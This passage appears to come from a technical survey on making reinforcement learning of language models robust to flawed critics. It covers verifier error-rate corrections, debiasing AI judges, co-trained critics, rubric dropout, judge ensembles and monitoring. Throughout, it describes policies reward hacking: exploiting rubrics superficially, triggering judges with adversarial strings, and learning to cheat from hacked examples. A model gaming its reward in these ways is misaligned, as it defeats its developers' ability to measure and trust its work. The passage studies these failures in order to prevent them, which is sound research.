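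The paper also reports that rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof was worse than plain majority voting, by 7.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. But the two rewards are identical as described, because the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The gap must have another cause, perhaps a chance difference in when the runs began to collapse.

Another option is to buy correct answers for some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong majority answers cause the collapse, since training stayed stable when they left those problems out. They then showed that the choice of problems to label matters. They measure the value of a label by the distance between two lists of advantages for the same attempts:

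$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert$$

Here *A* uses the true answer and *Ã* uses the majority answer as the label. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the majority label reverses every advantage and the distance is 5.66. If the other three are wrong too, the true advantages are all zero, but the majority label makes them nonzero and the distance is 2.83. If the majority answer is right, the advantages don't change.

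Training stayed stable when the researchers labelled the problems with the largest distances, but still collapsed when they chose problems at random or by how much the attempts disagreed. Calculating the distance requires the label, so their practical method trains two small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the answers are distributed. The method uses the majority answers that look reliable, obtains labels for the most valuable of the remaining problems and drops the others.

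With labels for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the performance of training on all the labels. Some of the gain probably comes from dropping doubtful problems, which needs no labels.

Even an unreliable outside source can help if it is used only to weight votes. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Liao and colleagues in which a tool-based verifier's approvals were right only 25–39% of the time. Training that used its verdicts as vote weights beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to discard answers made the results worse.

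### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can undo their average effect without a better verifier. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and has a Youden's J of *J*, the corrected reward for a verdict *r* of 1 or 0 is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{J}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.5. The corrected reward is then 1.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail. Right answers earn 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same as under a perfect verifier. The corrected rewards are noisier, though. A mistaken verdict shifts the reward by 2 points here, and would shift it by 10 if J were 0.1.

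This correction has to be applied after group-relative training converts rewards into advantages, because that step would cancel it. Applied afterward, it mostly makes the update larger. Egashira and colleagues describe one such method as effectively a change in the learning rate. Such a correction can make up for slow learning and restore the balance between the reward and a KL penalty, but it can't reverse an update that points the wrong way.

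Gupta and Joshi report results for two versions of the correction. The first needs only the false-rejection rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier. When the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, the correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The second version uses both the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates for reward models from labelled examples, and the correction improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

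These methods assume that the error rates are the same for every question, and they fail when errors follow the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer to that question. If the answer key is right for 80 questions but lists the model's wrong answer for the other 20, the verifier has a J of 1 on the 80 and −1 on the 20, or 0.6 overall. Dividing by 0.6 strengthens the training signal equally on all 100 questions, including the 20 where the wrong answer is rewarded. In the survey, the correction failed on such labels even when researchers gave it the true error rates, and the only remedy that worked was rechecking the answer key.

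No study in the survey tested either version against errors that the policy can learn to trigger. The rate of those errors changes during training, so a correction based on an earlier rate would probably be out of date.

### Debiasing an AI judge with human preferences

When the critic compares answers instead of marking them right or wrong, a sample of human comparisons can show which way it leans. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a large set of *N* pairs that an AI judge has labelled with a smaller set of *n* pairs that people have labelled. The judge also labels the human pairs, which reveals its errors. For DPO, the corrected training loss is

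$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat{z}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w\,\bigl[\ell(\hat{z}) - \ell(z)\bigr]$$

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, $\hat{z}$ is the judge's preference and *z* is the person's. The first sum trains on the judge's labels as if they were correct. The second estimates how much the judge's errors have distorted that loss and subtracts the distortion.

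The same arithmetic works for a simple percentage. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a separate sample of 500 pairs, the judge picks it in 71% and people pick it in 56%, so the judge's lean is 15 points and the corrected figure is 55%. Pooling the human labels with the judge's would give 69%, because only 500 of the 10,500 labels would come from people.

The judge's labels help more when it agrees with people more often. The human sample alone has a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected estimate, which adds 10,000 judge labels, has a standard error of 1.8 points if the judge and people disagree on 17% of pairs. If they disagree on 25%, the error is still 2.2 points, so the extra labels don't help. The regression correction of pass rates has a similar limit.

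The weight *w* accounts for the possibility that the two sets of answers come from different models. If the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs produces an answer three times as often as the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs, that answer counts three times as much. These weights can become extreme for long answers. A 100-token answer that is 5% more probable at each token under the first model gets a weight of about 130, so a few human pairs could dominate the correction.

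The second method in the paper doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference policy's, then subtracts the judge's average error. Answers that the current policy is likely to write get more weight in that average, so the correction changes as the policy does. Xia and colleagues prove that in large samples the estimate is as precise as the two kinds of data allow. The method also limits extreme weights, which makes training more stable but can bring back some of the judge's lean.

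On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, both methods performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone. Unlike the correction for fixed error rates, they can remove a selective lean, such as one towards long answers, if the human sample includes answers with that feature. If the policy later starts using a phrase that appears in none of the human pairs, no weighting can reveal that the judge overrates it. Repeated training therefore needs fresh human comparisons of the current policy's answers.

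### Updating the critic with the policy

A fixed critic can become outdated even if it was accurate at first. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents on four simulated tasks and found that the typical causes of failure changed as the agents improved. Their method, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the policy. The policy makes an attempt, the critic writes eight different diagnoses of it, and the policy tries again with each one. An external score for the new attempts trains the policy, and the critic earns a reward for the improvement:

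$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_{\text{before}} + 0.1}{1 - s_{\text{after}} + 0.1}$$

Because of the logarithm, the same improvement earns more when it starts from a higher value. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Training removes some of this difference because the critic's eight diagnoses are compared only with each other and all start from the same attempt.

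The researchers also ran ECHO with a frozen critic. The table compares both versions with ordinary GRPO.

| Policy and task | GRPO | ECHO, frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, web search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, online shopping | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
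| Qwen2.5-7B, household tasks | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science experiments | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web search | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

The frozen critic did worse than no critic in two of the four environments with the smaller policy, but only in the science experiments with the larger one. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the policy following outdated advice too closely. But the critic started as the same model as the policy, so a critic frozen from the start would never have learned to give advice on these tasks. To isolate the effect of outdated advice, they would have had to train a critic first and freeze it later.

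ECHO's critic also has an easier task than most critics in this literature, because it only gives advice and an external score decides what counts as success. If that score were biased, the critic would learn to recommend whatever the score overrates, and the policy would learn to produce it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The experiment shows that an updated critic can stay useful, but it doesn't show that a critic stays accurate when its own verdicts are the reward. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the judge learned from its own model's verdicts and became more lenient.

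Updating the critic may also fail to address the actual problem. *RLVP* (2026) tested a model as a critic of its own rule violations in runs where every attempt at the task failed. The critic caught every violation but had a false alarm rate of about 6%. It had no useful effect on training, whether frozen or updated, while a simple program that applied the same rule worked in every run. *RLVP* attributes the critic's failure to the false alarms. Random false alarms at that rate would leave J at 0.94 and should do little harm, so they may have been concentrated in particular behaviours, or violations may have been so rare that false alarms outnumbered them.

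Developers can instead retrain a critic on the tricks that fool it. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge approve wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. This retraining cut the average number of false acceptances in GRPO runs from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

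A rubric can also change during training. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with a stronger judge's preferences in an ordinary GRPO run. The rubric gave no usable ranking for 27.6% of answer pairs and an unreliable one for another 34.0%, including 19.8% that it ranked backwards. Their system, HarnessRL, rewrites criteria that the policy has learned to satisfy superficially. It accepts such a rewrite only if the current answers then score lower, because a higher score could mean the new wording is just more lenient.

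By the end of training, HarnessRL's rewards agreed with the stronger judge on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 38.4% under GRPO. The policy also scored about 3 points higher than with the best competing method. HarnessRL also changes the choice of tasks and gives the policy hints, so the gains can't all be attributed to the new criteria.

Moonshot AI's technical report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes a way to keep a critic grounded in verifiable results as it is updated. On open-ended tasks, K2 compares pairs of its own answers against written rubrics, and the results become the reward. Moonshot keeps refining the critic on the policy's current attempts at tasks that a program can check, hoping that better judgment on those tasks carries over to open-ended ones. The report doesn't measure how much this refinement contributes. It warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident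 even when a question is ambiguous. Checkable mathematics problems would do little to correct that lean, since they don't teach the critic when an essay should express doubt.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria count at every step. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could outscore the others just by being judged on easier criteria.

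Dropout only rescales the average advantage, but it makes the reward for one-sided answers noisier. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first answer's lead comes from a single criterion, and the second's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy one criterion.

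They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, for a gold score every 20 steps. The earlier example, in which the gold score peaked near step 240 while the proxy climbed to 72%, is the 8-billion-parameter model's medical run without dropout. The table compares the best gold score without dropout with the average gold scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

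| Model and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout improved the late scores by up to 7 points, but it didn't prevent the decline. For the larger model in science, an ordinary run stopped at its peak would have scored 10 points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't get a gold score and doesn't know when to stop. Each condition had only one run, although the pattern recurred across model sizes.

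At 60% dropout, the medical score fell slightly below that of ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Dropout is also less effective when criteria repeat each other. If three criteria all require a clear structure, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three 50% of the time, and it improved the gold score further at every model size.

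Dropout can't correct a judge that is lenient on every criterion, because the judge will still be too lenient on the criteria that remain. In the larger model's medical run, the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but the gold judge rejected was 37.2% with 50% dropout and 40.4% without dropout.

### Pooling several judges

If judges lean in different directions, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), tested this in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with five different judges and the same rubrics. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether the model was trained this way at all.

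Training on the average of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a policy that scored 0.307, lower than the policy trained with DeepSeek alone. The pair became useful when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, which raised the policy's score to 0.347. They did this by replacing the reward for each of these answers with its group's average, which sets the answer's advantage to zero.

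The best policy scored 0.364. It learned from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Training used the same rule for disagreements and gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned some of its grader's preferences. The 0.347 result avoids this problem, but its lead over the best single judge is less than 0.01. On difficult science questions with fixed answers, the best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%.

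Pooling verdicts works poorly when judges make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same judge and measured how strongly the errors were correlated. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent judges would be right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority would be right only 71% of the time, according to the formula that best fit their results.

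Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding by Kohli that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. These results come from evaluation, but training is likely to make the problem worse, because a policy gains most from answers that every judge in the pool overrates. A rule that discards disagreements can't filter out those answers, since the judges agree on them.

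Many AI judges favour long answers. In experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, training with DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini as the only judge made answers more than twice as long. With GPT-4o-mini, adding a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score on a sample of HealthBench from 0.296 to 0.314. When developers know which feature a critic overrates, penalising it directly can be cheaper than adding judges.

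### What to monitor

The most informative measurements are the critic's false acceptance and false rejection rates on the current policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the two separately at the start and end of training, but a developer who wants to intervene during training needs them more often. Each time, people or a more reliable checker must label a fresh sample of answers, because the older answers don't show habits the policy has picked up since.

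A critic that accepts none of 300 wrong answers in an initial test could still have a true false-acceptance rate as high as 1%. Even a rate that low may matter. In the distillation experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, hacks in about 1% of the training examples were enough to make two models cheat in most of their attempts after reinforcement learning.

The second measurement is a gold score plotted alongside the proxy score. A critic that is too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount can shift one curve but can't make the two diverge.

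With pass-or-fail verdicts, however, the gap between the curves can change even if the critic doesn't. Suppose a verifier always accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. When the policy's true accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, the reported pass rate rises from 49.5% to 69%, and the gap shrinks from 19.5 points to 9. The curves must move in the same direction when the error rates are constant and J is positive, so if they move in opposite directions by more than chance would explain, either the critic's error rates or the gold judge's have changed.

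The gold score can improve even while the critic is failing. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on every second step, true accuracy recovered, but the faulty verifier's false-acceptance rate still rose to 100% in most cases. A developer who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the faulty verifier was safe to use alone. Measuring its error rate on the policy's current answers would show that it now accepted everything.
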